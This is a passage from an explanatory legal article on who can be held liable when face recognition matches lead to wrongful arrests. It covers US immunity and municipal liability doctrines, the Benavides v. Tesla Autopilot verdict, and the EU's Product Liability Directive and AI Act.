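The ruling may do little for someone arrested after a witness picked them from a line-up. Officers keep their immunity if they had "arguable probable cause", meaning that a reasonable officer could have believed, even mistakenly, that the evidence was sufficient. In *Vaughn Neita v. City of Chicago* (2025), the trial court granted immunity on this basis to officers who had arrested a man for animal abuse, but the appeals court, in an opinion by Jackson-Akiwumi, found that important facts were still in dispute. A witness's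 confident choice usually gives an officer at least arguable probable cause, even when the witness has only repeated the software's mistake. A federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit detective in August 2025, finding that she had not shown a lack of probable cause.

The Osorio ruling therefore protects most clearly against arrests made without any second check, and much less against arrests based on a tainted line-up, as many of the known ones were.

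### Suing the city

Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff suing a city under Section 1983 over an officer's constitutional violation has had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused it. A custom is a practice so widespread and settled that it works like a policy, whatever the written rules require. Inadequate training can also count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk, and courts usually want to see a pattern of earlier violations. However, cities can't claim qualified immunity.

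The suits show how lawyers combine these routes.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Software vendor sued? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, its police chief and a detective | No |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville | No |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo and a detective | No |

According to ABC News, Lipps alleges that Fargo's police did not adequately train officers to use face recognition and refused to supervise them despite knowing the risk. The ACLU's amended complaint for Dillon faults Jacksonville Beach for hiring the lead investigator, among other things.

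If an officer ignores a corroboration rule in a single arrest, the rule probably still protects the city, which can argue that the officer violated its policy rather than carried it out. If officers repeatedly ignore the rule and their commanders know it, the rule starts to help the plaintiff. The real custom is then to arrest without corroboration, and the city can hardly deny knowing that matches can be wrong, because its own rule warns of it.

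The second argument needs evidence about other arrests. The Washington Post counted four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, which might help someone suing that city even if some of the suspects were guilty, because an arrest without probable cause is unlawful either way. But a court might find four arrests too few, particularly if nobody in charge knew about them.

Municipal liability law gives cities a bad incentive, because a city that never counts its breaches is harder to sue. An audit that finds dozens of them puts the city's leaders on notice, so if they do nothing, the next person arrested has a stronger case. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspecting their own results for the sake of legitimacy, and liability law adds a financial reason.

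Some policies also include clauses meant to limit their use in court. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a template face recognition policy with a clause that limits the consequences of a violation to internal discipline or criminal charges. Even without that clause, breaking a department's rule would not in itself violate the Constitution. But the clause probably can't stop a federal court from treating the rule as evidence of what the city knew.

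The sums have been modest so far. Besides Detroit's payment to Williams, Woodbridge, New Jersey, reportedly paid Nijeer Parks $300,000. Officers rarely pay. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied police departments across the country and found in 2014 that officers had personally paid about 0.02% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. Taxpayers therefore cover nearly all of the cost, even though a detective can take most of the public blame.

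### Why vendors are seldom defendants

A perfect matcher would have prevented most of the known arrests, yet none of the suits in the table names the company that made the software as a defendant. Section 1983 covers people who exercise government authority, and selling software to the police normally doesn't count as exercising it. Ordinary product liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The vendor can also argue that it instructed officers in its manual to treat a match as a lead, and that the police caused the arrest by ignoring that instruction.

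Sometimes the plaintiff doesn't know whom to sue. Nobody has disclosed which software returned Kimberlee Williams's name. In Dillon's case, the public agency behind the search system was known. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) originally named the agency's head, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri of Pinellas County, but the amended complaint leaves him out. The case is now about what the police did with the match and hardly at all about who supplied it.

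### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has decided a lawsuit against Tesla over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

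In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. McGee had already settled with the victims, but Florida juries can assign a share of fault to someone who is no longer in the case, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

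The jury was judging fault as well as causation, so these percentages are not causal shares. If the crash required both a distracted driver and a car that failed to stop him, each was a but-for cause, and the Shapley method would assign each a half share. The jury evidently thought McGee had behaved worse.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) makes the best case against the verdict. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance, and the plaintiffs identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. Braking for objects beside the road could also make a car stop needlessly and be hit from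 behind. The brief argues that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding others.

Electrek replies that McGee relied on Autopilot to prevent a crash, and blames Tesla's marketing for his belief that it would. If he did rely on it, the feature changed how he drove, just as a better matcher might change how a detective checks a match. A maker that can foresee such offsetting behaviour has some reason to design against it, but a court deciding whether the design was reasonable should count the cost of doing so in the maker's favour.

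Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's compensatory share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

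The same arguments could apply to a face matcher. A plaintiff could say that the vendor should have rejected images as poor as the one of Gatlin's masked lookalike, or set a threshold by default, because it could foresee that officers would treat the top candidate as the culprit. The vendor would answer that investigators need leads from poor images and that trained police officers had clear instructions. Its defence would be stronger than Tesla's because the software didn't physically hurt anyone, but weaker because vendors already offer the threshold that a plaintiff would ask for.

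### The rules in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the developer refuses. These powers would matter in a dispute like *Benavides*. Electrek reports that the judge in that case sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

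The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause the damage, the developer still owes the injured person the full amount and may then try to recover some of it from the third party. A vendor whose defective matcher wrongly matched an innocent man couldn't reduce what it owed him because a detective had also been careless.

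But he would first need a kind of damage that the directive covers, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or personal data. Time in jail is not covered. Lipps says she lost her home, car and other belongings while locked up. Under European rules she would probably recover nothing from a developer for these losses alone, because no defective product damaged the things she lost. A diagnosed psychological injury could give her a claim.

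The AI Act assigns separate duties to developers, which it calls providers, and to deployers. For high-risk systems, a category that includes most police face searches, the developer must manage foreseeable risks, test accuracy, explain the system's limits and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep logs. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage. A deployer that substantially modifies a system can take on the developer's duties, but lowering a threshold that the developer left adjustable probably doesn't count as a substantial modification.

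The EU's institutions have provisionally agreed to postpone these high-risk duties. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027.

The laws differ most in cases like Jason Vernau's, where the police are wrong even though the software is right. The table applies each law to his case as if he had been arrested where that law is in force.

| Law | Whom it could reach | A correct match to the wrong video |
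|---|---|---|
| Section 1983, individual claim | The detective | Doubtful, because he can say that he relied on the bank's report |
| Section 1983, claim against the city | The city | Only if there was a constitutional violation and a custom or poor training caused it |
| American product liability | The vendor | Very weak, since the software identified the right man |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The vendor | Also very weak, and three days in jail is not a listed kind of damage |
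| AI Act, developer's duties | The vendor | Probably no breach, if the instructions explain what a match can't prove |
| AI Act, deployer's duties | The police | Probably a breach, if nothing but the match connected him to the crime |

Only the deployer's duties under the AI Act deal directly with what went wrong, and they don't give the arrested person a right to compensation. Each country also decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. The Commission proposed a further directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, including harm caused by careless deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. Someone in Vernau's position would therefore depend on national law about police mistakes, and much of that law is older than the software.
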